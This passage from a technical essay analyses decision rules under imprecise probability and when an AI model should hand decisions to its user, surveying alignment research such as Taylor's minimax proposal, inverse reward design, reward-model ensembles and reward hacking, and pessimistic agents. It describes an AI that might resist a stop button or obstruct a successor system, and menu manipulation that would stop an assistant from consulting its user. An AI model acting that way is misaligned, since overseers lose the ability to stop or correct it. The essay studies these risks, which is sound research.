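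Interval dominance is faster to apply than maximality. By Troffaes's count, ten options require 20 expectations under interval dominance and 90 under maximality. Interval dominance never excludes an option that maximality permits, so he recommends it as a first filter. He also proves that the worst-case rule always selects a maximal option, though not necessarily an E-admissible one. In his example of six bets on a coin, with a probability of heads between 0.28 and 0.7, the worst-case rule selects a bet that pays the same whether the coin lands heads or tails. E-admissibility permits three other bets, maximality permits those three and the worst-case choice, and interval dominance permits all four and a fifth.

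### When caution and E-admissibility have nothing in common

*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2003) gives a simpler case. Option A pays 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't, option B pays the reverse, and option C pays 0.4 either way. The credal set contains every probability for the event from 0.25 to 0.75, so the expected values of A and B each range from 0.25 to 0.75.

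The worst-case rule selects C, because 0.4 is more than 0.25. E-admissibility permits A and B and forbids C, because under every distribution at least one of A and B is worth 0.5 or more. An assistant therefore cannot follow both rules. Maximality permits all three options, since neither A nor B alone is better than C under every distribution.

Minimax regret selects C, as the worst-case rule does, because C falls short of the best option by at most 0.35, while A and B can each fall short by 0.5. The Hurwicz rule selects C only if α is above 0.7.

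A coin toss changes the picture. Choosing A on heads and B on tails is worth 0.5 whether or not the event happens, so it is better than C under every distribution. Maximality then excludes C, and the worst-case rule abandons C for the coin toss. This is an instance of a theorem of Walley's, which Schervish and colleagues extend: if the assistant can randomise among its options and the credal set is closed and convex, maximality and E-admissibility permit exactly the same options. (A closed set includes its limiting cases, and a convex one includes every mixture of its members.)

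When deferring loses some utility, it can easily be like C. It is a hedge between acting and stopping, and an assistant may find it reasonably good under every distribution but best under none.

### Two priors for the hotel booking

To apply this to deference, suppose the assistant in the hotel example can't decide between two priors for U, the booking's value to Alice. The optimistic prior is uniform from −40 to 60, as in Russell's case, and the pessimistic one is uniform from −60 to 40. Alice is rational and knows U, and consulting her lowers the payoff by c.

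Under the pessimistic prior, the booking is worth −10 on average. Alice would welcome it with probability 0.4, and in that case it is worth 20 on average, so letting her decide is worth 0.4 × 20 = 8, minus the cost. The expected utilities are as follows.

| Option | Optimistic prior | Pessimistic prior |
|---|---|---|
| Book without asking | 10 | −10 |
| Hand over | 18 − c | 8 − c |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

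If c is below 8, handing over is the best option under both priors. Above 8, booking is best under the optimistic prior and doing nothing is best under the pessimistic one. For instance, if c is 10, handing over is worth 8 under the optimistic prior and −2 under the pessimistic one.

The worst-case rule then selects doing nothing, because the lower expectations are −10 for booking, −2 for handing over and 0 for doing nothing. The most optimistic rule selects booking, whose upper expectation of 10 exceeds the 8 for handing over. Minimax regret selects handing over, which falls short of the best option by 2 under either prior. Booking falls short by 10 under the pessimistic prior, and doing nothing falls short by 10 under the optimistic one. Maximality permits all three, since no option is better than another under both priors.

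With only these two priors in the set, E-admissibility permits booking and doing nothing but not handing over. It would permit handing over if either of the others were the only alternative, but handing over isn't the best of the three under either prior. If the set also contains mixtures of the two priors, E-admissibility permits handing over too. Under an equal mixture, booking and doing nothing are each worth 0, and handing over is worth 13 − 10 = 3. At this cost, handing over is best under every mixture that gives the optimistic prior between 20% and 80% of the weight.

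Whether mixtures belong in the set depends on what the set represents. If the assistant has two hypotheses about Alice and no idea how likely each is, a prior that leaves both open seems a reasonable member. If the priors are the firm opinions of two people the assistant serves, an equal mixture may be an opinion that neither holds. An assistant that uses E-admissibility might therefore be allowed to consult Alice in the first case but not in the second, even with the same numbers. Adding mixtures makes no difference to the worst-case rule, the Hurwicz rule, minimax regret, maximality or interval dominance.

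The next table gives the highest cost at which each rule still leads to handing over. "Requires" means that handing over is the only option the rule allows. At that highest cost, handing over ties with another option.

| Rule | At c = 10 | Requires handing over | Permits handing over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | Do nothing | below 8 | up to 8 |
| Most optimistic | Book | below 8 | up to 8 |
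| Single prior, equal weights | Hand over | below 13 | up to 13 |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.5 | Hand over | below 13 | up to 13 |
| Minimax regret | Hand over | below 18 | up to 18 |
| E-admissibility, two priors only | Book or do nothing | below 8 | up to 8 |
| E-admissibility, with mixtures | Any of the three | below 8 | up to 13 |
| Maximality | Any of the three | below 8 | up to 18 |
| Interval dominance | Any of the three | never | up to 18 |

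The worst-case rule gives Alice no more say here than the most optimistic rule does, although it is often considered the cautious choice. Above a cost of 8, an assistant using the worst-case rule drops the idea without mentioning it, and one using the most optimistic rule books without asking. Dropping the idea is safer, but someone who wants to be consulted would do better with an assistant that averages the two priors.

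In this example, the worst-case rule also gets nothing out of imprecision that plain pessimism wouldn't provide. The pessimistic prior is the optimistic one shifted down by 20, so no option does better under it. The worst-case assistant therefore behaves exactly like an expected-utility maximiser that holds the pessimistic prior. For the same reason, a Hurwicz assistant behaves like one that gives the optimistic prior a weight of 1 − α. It hands over as long as

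c ≤ min(8 + 10α, 18 − 10α),

which is highest, at 13, when α is 0.5. An assistant that leans either way in its attitude to uncertainty defers less.

Minimax regret favours handing over at higher values of c than the other rules do. Once c exceeds 8, handing over falls short of the best option by c − 8 under each prior, while booking and doing nothing can each fall short by 10. Handing over therefore has the smallest maximum regret until c reaches 18. Halpern and Leung's definition, which measures regret against what would have been best had the assistant known U, gives the same limit. The largest expected regret is then 18 for booking, 18 for doing nothing and c for handing over.

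### Coin tosses and tempting offers

The limit of 18 holds only if the assistant cannot randomise. At a cost of 15, handing over is worth 3 under the optimistic prior and −7 under the pessimistic one. If the assistant tosses a coin, booking on heads and doing nothing on tails, its expected utility is 5 under the optimistic prior and −5 under the pessimistic one. The coin toss is better under both priors, so maximality excludes handing over. The same is true at every cost above 13, which is also the limit for E-admissibility with mixtures, as Walley's theorem implies.

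The coin toss also lowers the limit for minimax regret, to 13, because its largest shortfall is 5 and the shortfall from handing over exceeds 5 when c exceeds 13. Halpern and Leung's robot still checks, but only narrowly, since checking has a regret of 4,999 and a coin toss between continuing and going back has a regret of 5,000. Most people would be annoyed to learn that their assistant had tossed a coin over a hotel room instead of asking. In the model, however, the only objection to consulting Alice is its cost, so that annoyance would affect the choice only if the payoffs included it.

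Menu dependence seems a more serious problem for minimax regret. With the cost back at 10, the rule favours handing over. Suppose the hotel's website then adds a two-night offer that expires before the assistant can ask about it. The offer doubles the value of the one-night booking under each prior, to 20 under the optimistic one and −20 under the pessimistic one. Consulting Alice about the single night now has a shortfall of 20 − 8 = 12 under the optimistic prior, while the largest shortfall from booking it without asking is still 10. The assistant therefore rejects the two-night offer and books the single night without asking.

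Anyone who can add options to the menu could exploit this to stop the assistant from consulting its user, and a hotel has an obvious motive to do so. Adding options doesn't work against the worst-case rule, which gives each option a value that doesn't depend on the other options. It also doesn't work against maximality, which would still permit handing over.

### How wide the set is

The two-prior set is narrow, and a designer who takes ignorance seriously might want a much wider one. The widest set contains every distribution on the range from −40 to 60, including one under which Alice would certainly hate the room and one under which she would certainly love it. The lower expectation of booking is then −40. If handing over carries no penalty, its lower expectation is 0, because Alice says no under the distributions where she would certainly dislike the room. Doing nothing is also worth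 0, so the worst-case rule leaves the assistant indifferent between handing over and doing nothing.

Bradley considers resolving ties of this kind by removing, before the worst-case rule is applied, every option that some alternative matches or beats under every distribution and beats under at least one. This would rule out doing nothing, so the assistant would hand over the decision. But it works only when consulting has no cost. At a cost of 0.01, the lower expectation of handing over is −0.01, and the assistant drops the idea without telling Alice. Under minimax regret with the same set of distributions, the assistant would consult her at any cost up to 40, or up to 24 if it can randomise.

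Between a single prior and total ignorance, the worst-case rule behaves in a way that is easy to miss if one looks only at the extremes. Suppose the assistant gives weight 1 − w to the optimistic prior, and lets the remaining weight w go to any distribution at all on the same range. The lower expectations are then

booking: 10(1 − w) − 40w,

handing over: 18(1 − w) − c,

doing nothing: 0.

The assistant hands over as long as

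c ≤ min(8 + 32w, 18 − 18w).

The limit is 8 when w is 0, as for the single prior. It rises to 14.4 when w is 0.2, then falls to 9 when w is 0.5 and to 0 when w is 1. Moderate imprecision therefore makes a worst-case assistant considerably more willing to consult Alice, while a large amount makes it less willing. The limit peaks where the lower expectation of booking reaches 0. Up to that point, more imprecision mainly makes booking less attractive. Beyond it, booking is no longer a serious alternative, and more imprecision only reduces the gain the assistant can count on from consulting her.

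### When consulting is free

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, under a single prior, deferring to Alice is at least as good as acting or stopping if she is rational. The same holds under every distribution in a credal set, however much the distributions differ about what she wants.

Five of the six rules respect this unanimity, so they allow the assistant to hand over when doing so is free. If E_P[f] ≥ E_P[g] for every P, then low(f) is at least low(g) and high(f) is at least high(g), so the worst-case and Hurwicz rules rank f at least as high as g. An option that is best under every distribution has zero regret, so minimax regret allows it. It is also E-admissible, which requires only one distribution under which it is best, and maximal, because no alternative is better under any distribution. Benavoli and colleagues prove a parallel result for a person with several competing utility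 functions. If she is rational, handing over to her is never dominated under either their version of maximality or their version of E-admissibility.

Interval dominance also permits handing over, but it doesn't respect unanimity. With the two hotel priors and c = 0, the value of booking ranges over [−10, 10] and the value of handing over ranges over [8, 18]. Because these ranges overlap, the rule permits booking without asking, even though handing over is better by 8 under the optimistic prior and by 18 under the pessimistic one. The ranges overlap because booking is worth 10 under the optimistic prior, while handing over is worth only 8 under the pessimistic one.

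Echenique and colleagues describe a similar mistake in auctions where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. People who compare options this way may bid more than an item is worth to them, as if bidding aggressively would make others bid less. An assistant that relies on interval dominance to book without asking Alice is reasoning as if not asking would make her like hotels more. Echenique and colleagues show that such preferences satisfy monotonicity in general only when they reduce to expected utility with a single prior, so the mistake isn't due to an unlucky choice of priors.

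Before applying any rule, Troffaes removes every option that another option matches or beats in every state of the world and beats in at least one. If consulting Alice is free, this step removes booking without asking. If consulting her costs even a penny, booking without asking is slightly better whenever she wants the room, so it is not removed, and interval dominance then permits it. The assistant may therefore book without asking even though consulting her has a higher expected value under both priors, by almost 8 or more. For a designer who wants deference, this seems a sufficient reason not to use interval dominance as the final rule, whatever its merits as a filter.

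The other five rules require handing over if the set is closed and every distribution in it gives some probability to the booking being good and some to its being bad. Handing over is then strictly better than the alternatives under each distribution. If the set includes a distribution under which Alice would certainly love the room, booking ties with handing over under that distribution. E-admissibility and maximality then permit both, unless the assistant first removes any option that is never better and sometimes worse than another.

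The same reasoning applies if handing the decision to Alice lowers utility by a small amount c. Under any one distribution, the gain from handing over, before subtracting c, is min(G, L), the smaller of the expected gain and expected loss from acting. If c is below the smallest value of min(G, L) in a closed credal set, all five rules require the assistant to hand over. In the two-prior example, that value is 8. Adding a single distribution under which the sign of U is certain reduces it to zero, and whether the assistant hands over for any positive c then depends on the rule.

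## Worst-case choice over possible objectives in AI research

AI researchers who want a machine to be careful about values often give it a set of candidate objectives without assigning them probabilities. The machine then applies the worst-case rule, which scores each option by its lowest value under any candidate. This is equivalent to using the widest credal set over those candidates. In the hotel example, that set made the assistant drop the idea without telling Alice as soon as consulting her had any downside. Results in the research are mostly consistent with this, with some informative exceptions.

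### Taylor's minimax proposal

Jessica Taylor proposed the rule on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, as a way to build an AI that has little impact on the world. The designers don't know the right utility function but are confident that it belongs to some set V. They program the AI to choose the policy π that maximises

min over v in V of E[v(X) | O; π],

where X is the outcome and O is a body of observations about our world that the AI has from the start. Each v assigns an expected utility of 0 to the status quo, meaning what would happen if the AI shut down at once. Shutting down therefore guarantees 0, and the AI will do something else only if no candidate loses by it in expectation.

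An assistant built this way could move Alice to a better room at the same price if no candidate objective ranks that as worse. It couldn't book the expensive hotel if one candidate objective ranks saving her money higher.

The same guarantee can paralyse the AI. If V contains both v and −v, any gain on one is an equal loss on the other, so no policy guarantees more than 0 and the AI may as well shut down. The designers must therefore know enough about people's preferences to exclude such opposites from V.

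The observations in O stop the AI from sacrificing one candidate in our world and making up for it in another world it considers possible. O should also include everything the designers know, because a policy that harms no candidate given the AI's information may harm one given theirs. Taylor found this requirement worrying because nobody can write down everything they remember.

Another worry is that one candidate objective may be a mistake. People might notice this and build a successor without it, and an AI that cared about the mistaken objective could try to stop them. Setting the zero point at the status quo gives some protection, because the status quo includes people building the successor, so preventing this would score below 0 on the successor's objective. But this helps only if that objective is in V.

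### Learning without a prior over objectives

Taylor also wanted the AI to learn which candidate is right. She therefore evaluates each v in a world where v is correct, replacing E[v(X) | O; π] with E[v(X) | O; π, v]. The evidence the AI expects can then differ between candidates.

Her example has two candidate objectives, v₁ and v₂, and three outcomes. The first outcome is worth 5 under v₁ and 0 under v₂, the second is worth 0 under v₁ and 5 under v₂, and the third is a compromise worth 3 under both. With no evidence, the AI takes the compromise. Suppose it will first see a signal that points to the correct candidate 75% of the time. Following the signal has an expected value of 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 whichever candidate is correct, so the guaranteed expected value rises from 3 to 3.75. This calculation uses the signal's accuracy but no prior over the candidates.

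If the signal were Alice's answer to a question, the AI should give up to 0.75 to hear it. If she is right less than 60% of the time, the AI shouldn't ask, because following her answer would be worth less than 3.

So a worst-case agent can have a reason to ask, even with the widest possible set. In the hotel example, the agent had no reason to ask because doing nothing was already the best option under the worst candidate, and no answer could improve the outcome under that candidate. Taylor's compromise isn't the best option under either candidate, so an answer can improve the outcome under both.

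The figure of 3.75 holds only if the AI chooses its policy before it sees the signal and then sticks to it. If the signal points to v₁, the other candidate is still possible, and under it the first outcome is worth 0. An AI that reapplied the worst-case rule then would go back to the compromise.

O also limits what the AI can learn. The more the AI knows at the start, the less any later observation depends on which candidate is correct. Taylor saw no clear way to restore this learning without relaxing the safety guarantee.

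### A main goal and a stop button

To get useful work out of such an AI, Taylor adds a main objective u with a small weight ε. The AI maximises

ε E[u(X) | O; π, u] + min over v in V of E[v(X) | O; π, v].

The AI pursues u while trying not to reduce any candidate objective v by much. It can always shut down, which scores 0 on the second term, so it accepts a loss on that term only if ε times the gain in u makes up for it. If ε is 0.01 and the values of policies under u differ by at most 100, the expected loss on any v is at most 1.

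Suppose Alice now has a stop button, which she is less likely to press if u is the right objective. Cases where she presses it then have little weight in the term for u, so the AI can pursue u when she doesn't press it and act more conservatively when she does.

An AI that acts conservatively may not stop when told to. If it has already reduced some v in pursuit of u by the time Alice presses the button, the best way to raise the minimum is to repair the damage. For example, suppose the assistant has paid a deposit on the hotel, and one candidate in V values Alice's savings. When she tells it to stop, it may start arguing with the hotel about a refund. A more capable system could do a great deal to repair damage, a possibility Taylor called "quite dangerous". The bound on expected losses is reassuring only if the system can be trusted to calculate it correctly. Taylor's proposal makes the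 AI cautious, but does not make it ask a human or shut down reliably.

### Zero points and scales

A utility function represents someone's preferences equally well if we add a constant to all its values or multiply them all by a positive number. An expected-utility maximiser with a prior over several utility functions can ignore the constants, since they change every option's expected value by the same amount. The constants matter under the worst-case rule because they help determine which utility function gives an option its lowest value.

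In the earlier example, the hotel booking is worth 60 if Alice welcomes it and −40 if she doesn't, and consulting her lowers the value by 6. These two cases can be treated as two candidate objectives. The table shows each option's lowest value across the two objectives after adding a constant to every option's value under the objective on which she dislikes the hotel.

| Constant added | Book | Hand over | Do nothing | Worst-case choice |
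|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −40 | −6 | 0 | Do nothing |
| 50 | 10 | 44 | 0 | Hand over |
| 100 | 60 | 54 | 0 | Book |

Alice's preferences are the same in every row, but a choice unrelated to them determines whether the assistant drops the idea, consults her or books without asking.

Fixing the status quo at 0 removes this freedom but doesn't fix the scale. Suppose one plan gains 6 on comfort and 2 on savings, and another gains 3 on comfort and 4 on savings. The worst-case rule selects the second plan, with a minimum of 3. If we count savings in units a third as large, the minimums become 6 and 3, and the rule selects the first. Under Taylor's rule, rescaling never affects whether a plan beats shutting down, since it can't turn a gain into a loss. It does affect which plan the AI carries out, and the AI can end up spending most of its effort on a candidate objective that is hard to raise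 above 0. A softer version of the minimum, which gives some weight to large gains on other candidates, would reduce this effect.

Minimax regret avoids the problem with constants, because adding a constant to the value of every option under one candidate objective doesn't change how far each option falls short of the best one. It still depends on the scale used for each candidate's values.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

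In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) encountered the zero-point problem in a working system. They treat a designer's reward function as evidence of what she wants, because she wrote it with particular situations in mind. In their example, she trains a robot on maps with dirt, grass and a target but no lava, so her function doesn't cover lava.

The robot assumes that its designer is more likely to write a reward function if the resulting behaviour on the training maps does well by her true objective. Lava never appears on those maps, so functions that penalise it fit the evidence as well as functions that don't. The robot samples reward functions from its updated beliefs and takes the route with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. Although it starts with a single prior, it chooses the route using only the set of sampled functions, without weighing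 them by probability.

If every reward function in the sample gives some action a value of 0, the robot takes that action unless another is better under all of them. But which action gets 0 depends on an arbitrary choice in how the programmers describe the world. The paper tests three reference points. Setting the starting position to 0 makes the robot stay put when it is very unsure. Setting the average behaviour from training to 0 makes it fall back on that behaviour. The third adjusts for how much reward each function makes available across the whole map. The training average worked best, probably because the new maps resembled the old ones, and the best choice may differ elsewhere.

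On test maps with 5% lava, the robot mostly avoided the lava, while a robot that took the written reward literally often drove into it. The method did less well when the robot had to rely on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target. The method made the robot cautious but did not lead it to ask questions. Such a robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, as the paper concedes, and its authors expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key next step.

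Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) took that step in *Active Inverse Reward Design*. Their assistant shops for flights for a user who forgot to say that she dislikes overnight ones. It shows her a few reward functions at a time and asks which is best, choosing the sets it expects to learn most from. In one test, after about five answers, this approach led to better choices in new environments than the original method, even when the small sets were chosen at random. The system measures expected information with a single distribution and plans with the average reward, so it doesn't use the worst-case rule. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines questions with risk-averse planning, but there too the questions don't come from the planning rule.

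### Several reward models for one language model

Developers of language models often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train the language model to get high scores from it. If this training goes too far, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse. A popular remedy is to train an ensemble of several reward models. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists three ways of combining their scores: the average, the minimum, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Taking the minimum applies the worst-case rule, treating each reward model as a candidate objective.

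The choice of zero point matters here too. Comparing two answers to the same prompt gives only the difference in their rewards, so each reward model's zero is arbitrary and can differ between prompts. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) therefore sets the average reward of the training answers to 0 for each prompt. The language model then maximises the lowest reward in the ensemble, minus a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. Like the robot that falls back on its training behaviour, it is rewarded for an answer only to the extent that every reward model rates that answer above the average training answer.

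*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* favours a single model that predicts a whole distribution of rewards for each answer. One option it considers is to guard against the worst distribution close to the predicted one. With a penalty of strength λ for distance, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard formula for the resulting value is

−λ log E[exp(−r/λ)],

where r is the reward. For an answer equally likely to be worth 0 or 5, this gives about 0.7 when λ is 1 and 2.2 when λ is 10. The minimum is 0 and the average is 2.5, so λ sets the degree of pessimism.

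Other work applies pessimism at different stages. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses it when a system chooses among many answers it has generated, and *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) builds uncertainty about the reward into the language model's training.

These methods work only if the ensemble's members disagree where they are wrong. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that members can share errors even when they use different random seeds or are different models. It cites a 2022 experiment in which Gleave and Irving used an ensemble's disagreement to decide which comparisons to ask people about. This worked no better than choosing comparisons at random. Disagreement was only weakly related to error, partly because all the members started from the same language model. This matters for deference because an AI that consults people only when its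 candidate objectives disagree won't consult them about a mistake that all the candidates share.

These methods produce caution about which answers to reward. They don't give the language model an overseer to hand a decision to, although it can always reply with a question. Suppose one reward model scores two possible answers 8 and 2, the other scores them 2 and 8, and they score a clarifying question 5 and 4. The question ranks first by minimum score, with 4 against 2 for either answer, but last by average score, with 4.5 against 5. A worst-case ensemble could therefore encourage questions when every reward model gives them a moderate score. Real reward models may not score questions this way.

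### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) gives an early and unusually complete theory of a pessimistic agent that can defer to someone. The agent is uncertain about the world, including how its actions lead to rewards, rather than directly about a human's utility function. It starts with a prior over a countable set of world-models and updates it by Bayes' rule. To choose a policy, it collects the most probable models, in order, until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%. It then follows the policy whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest.

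Such an agent would explore very little, so it has a mentor who can choose actions for it. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and uses them to calculate the value of following the mentor. If this exceeds the worst-case value of the agent's own best plan by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor choose. It also does so if its own best plan has a worst-case value of 0, the lowest possible reward.

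Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring tends to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before, unless the mentor chooses the action that causes it. The second result applies even to disasters the designers never thought of.

The proof imagines, for any such event E, a world-model that matches the real world until E happens and predicts zero reward forever after. Until E happens, the two models make the same predictions, so no evidence can count against the imaginary one relative to the true one. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the imaginary model in its set, and any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then either finds a better plan or turns to the mentor. The probability that it causes E itself is at most

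(1 − β) / w(E),

where w(E) is the prior probability of the imaginary model. If that is one in a million, a guarantee of 99% requires the agent to leave out no more than a hundred-millionth of its belief. The general version is also intractable, as Cohen and Hutter acknowledge.

Unlike most worst-case designs, this agent hands over decisions, largely because of its separate test for consulting the mentor. The test favours the mentor because it uses the worst case to evaluate the agent's own plan but an ordinary random draw to evaluate the mentor. If the agent used the worst case for both, it would have much less reason to defer, because it could usually follow its best guess at the mentor's policy itself.

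### Infra-Bayesianism

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world is among the agent's models. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for agents that can't assume this, because the world is more complex than any model they could hold. As Kosoy explains on the podcast AXRP, a hypothesis in this theory can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For an infinite string of bits, a hypothesis might specify that every even-numbered bit is 0 and leave the odd-numbered bits open. This hypothesis corresponds to the convex set of all distributions in which the even-numbered bits are 0.

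The agent has a prior over such hypotheses and uses the worst case within each:

value of f = Σ wᵢ × (lowest E_P[f] for any P in Kᵢ),

where wᵢ is the weight of hypothesis i and Kᵢ is its set of distributions. The assistant that gave weight 1 − w to one prior for the hotel booking and left the remaining w to any distribution at all had beliefs of this form.

The theory also has its own update rule. Along with each distribution, the agent records the probability that distribution gave the evidence, and what the agent's policy would have earned under it had the evidence been different. In Taylor's example, suppose the signal points to v₁. Under v₁, this signal had probability 0.75, and the policy would have earned nothing had the signal pointed to v₂. Under v₂, this signal had probability 0.25, and the policy would have earned 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 from the other, correct signal. The first outcome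 now scores 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 under v₁ and 0 + 3.75 = 3.75 under v₂, while the compromise scores only 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 under v₁. The agent therefore follows the signal, as it planned to. An agent that conditioned each distribution separately would switch back to the compromise.

Researchers disagree about whether infra-Bayesianism suits an AI that is learning what people want. The theory normally takes the utility function as given, but one could treat a person's utility function as part of the unknown world, so that the worst case covers it too. Taylor's example shows that such an agent can still have reason to learn about people, even though it always expects the worst. Evidence can raise the value it can guarantee if the candidate utility functions predict different evidence and the agent's safe option is a compromise between them.

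A second worry, which is harder to dismiss, is that people may struggle to check what the AI has learned about them. The utility function that makes a worst-case agent behave well may look strange to them, because the agent combines it with a rule of choice that people don't use. The reply is that an AI that ranks gambles as we do must have a utility function like ours, up to a zero point and a scale, but this holds for agents that maximise expected utility. A worst-case agent could have Alice's utility function and still turn down gambles she would want it to take.

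Supporters of the worst-case rule value it because an agent that has learned enough does at least as well as the true hypothesis guarantees. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls the general guarantees proved so far "pretty weak". It adds that neither ordinary learning theory nor infra-Bayesianism has a good account of traps, which are actions with irreversible consequences. One would most want an AI to consult somebody before taking such actions.

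### The 2026 experiment

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* tests the theory on small problems. An infra-Bayesian agent with a single distribution behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent. In Newcomb's problem, where a predictor fills a box according to what it expects the agent to do, the agent chose the best policy at every level of the predictor's accuracy.

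In another problem, the agent chose between two slot machines. The first paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second paid 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities could change at every step, perhaps under an opponent's control. The agent always chose the second machine, which guaranteed an average payout of at least 0.4. The paper compares this agent with Bayesian agents that were certain of one extreme case, but notes that a Bayesian agent that spread its credence evenly would also have chosen the second machine.

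In the most informative test, which included traps, one arm paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other paid 1 with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the better-paying arm could also lose 1,000. Safe worlds had no such loss. The infra-Bayesian agent had an ordinary prior over which arm paid more, but no prior over whether the world was risky. The table gives the results for Bayesian agents that always chose the arm with the highest expected value. Regret is the reward lost compared with the best policy for someone who knew the true world.

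| Worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, prior 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

When most worlds were risky, the worst-case agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. It did poorly when most worlds were safe, because it learned which arm gave more reward and then avoided it. Choosing the worse arm in a safe world loses 0.4 on average, so the agent's median regret of 39.6 amounts to 99 such choices.

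The agent acts cautiously without asking questions, and the experiment had no overseer for it to ask. Adding one who knew whether the world was safe wouldn't have helped much. In a risky world, she would tell the agent to avoid the higher-reward arm, which it does anyway. Her answer can't improve the worst case, so the agent wouldn't give up any reward to get it, even though in a safe world the answer would gain it 0.4 on every pull. An agent that minimised regret would give up almost 0.4 per pull for the same answer.

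### Choosing questions by regret

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, used this feature of minimax regret to decide what to ask people. Their system knows how its actions change the world, but has only an upper and a lower bound on the reward for each action in each state. It finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret, along with the reward function and rival policy that produce that maximum. Then it asks whether a particular reward is at least the midpoint of its current bounds. It picks the reward based on how far apart the bounds are and how often either policy collects it, because narrowing the bounds on a reward that affects neither policy can't reduce the regret.

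On random problems with 50 unknown rewards, the system found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 yes-or-no questions on average. By then it had removed only about a third of its original uncertainty. A simpler strategy of always asking about the widest gap removed 84% of the uncertainty, but regret fell more slowly. In a larger problem about sharing computing resources between servers, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the possible rewards. When the worst-case rule was used to choose the policies and guide the questions, the questions covered 68% of the possible rewards but reduced regret less. After the first few questions, the regret-based policies even had better worst cases than those chosen with the worst-case rule, because the answers had been more useful.

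Regan and Boutilier's method has the system ask questions until the maximum regret is low enough, without weighing the utility lost by asking against the benefit of acting. A designer could add a stopping point based on the maximum regret. If it is 5, no answer can be worth more than 5, so a question isn't worth asking if asking it would reduce utility by more than that.

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018), a robot has to turn off a switch, and the quickest route would dirty a carpet. Other routes involve moving boxes or opening doors. The robot knows that it may change some things and must not change others, and it treats any change it is unsure about as forbidden. It can ask its user once about a limited number of these uncertain changes.

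The robot first works out which permissions could affect its route, so it ignores a box and a door that no good route involves. From the rest, it picks the question with the smallest maximum regret compared with any other question it could have asked. In 1,500 simulated trials with ten carpets, this method's advantage over a faster heuristic was largest when many carpets were relevant but the question could cover only a few. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) extends the approach to robots that start without a known safe route. These robots ask about as few side effects as possible until they find a safe route or prove that none exists.

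In this design, the robot uses regret to choose what to ask, and a fixed prohibition limits what it may do without an answer. The worst-case rule does both jobs badly on its own. Because the two are separate, a poor question can waste the user's time but can't make the robot unsafe. The robot makes the final choice of route, but it must respect the user's answer. If she says the carpet must stay clean, the robot won't cross it, however much time that would save.

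## Incomparable options and the choice of default

When the distributions in an agent's credal set rank two options differently, the agent has no preference between them. Something other than the credal set must then determine what it does, such as a rule that a robot may not cross a carpet until its user permits it. Economists and philosophers study this problem as one of incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked without treating them as tied.

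### From a credal set to a set of utility functions

Suppose Alice's objective is either comfort or savings, and the assistant doesn't know which. The table shows the value of three rooms under each objective, and each room's average value when comfort has probability p.

| Room | Comfort | Savings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suite | 10 | 0 | 10p |
| Standard | 6 | 5 | 5 + p |
| Hostel | 0 | 10 | 10 − 10p |

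The last column is itself a utility function. In general, a distribution P over objectives v yields

u_P(x) = Σ P(v) × v(x),

provided the objectives share a common scale. An assistant with the single prior P and nothing more to learn acts as if u_P were its objective. A credal set K yields one such function for each of its members, and the assistant prefers x to y outright only if u_P(x) is greater than u_P(y) for every P in K. This is one of the standard ways to represent incomplete preferences.

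If p can be anything from 0.3 to 0.8, the assistant can't rank the suite against the hostel, because as p rises, the suite's value increases from 3 to 8 and the hostel's falls from 7 to 2. If p is between 0.6 and 0.8, the suite ranks first, the standard room second and the hostel last for every value in that range. If p can be anything from 0 to 1, the assistant can rank one room above another only if it is better for both comfort and savings. Benavoli and colleagues use this rule for a person with several competing utility functions.

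The equivalence holds only for choices the assistant makes without learning anything first. The booking is worth 60 if Alice welcomes it and −40 if she doesn't, with p = 0.5, so the averaged function scores booking at 10 and doing nothing at 0. Handing over is worth 30, because it leads to whichever of these two outcomes Alice wants. The averaged function can't score it above 10, the higher of its scores for the two outcomes. To value handing over correctly, the assistant has to score it separately under each objective (60 and 0) and then average.

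### Ignorance and indecision

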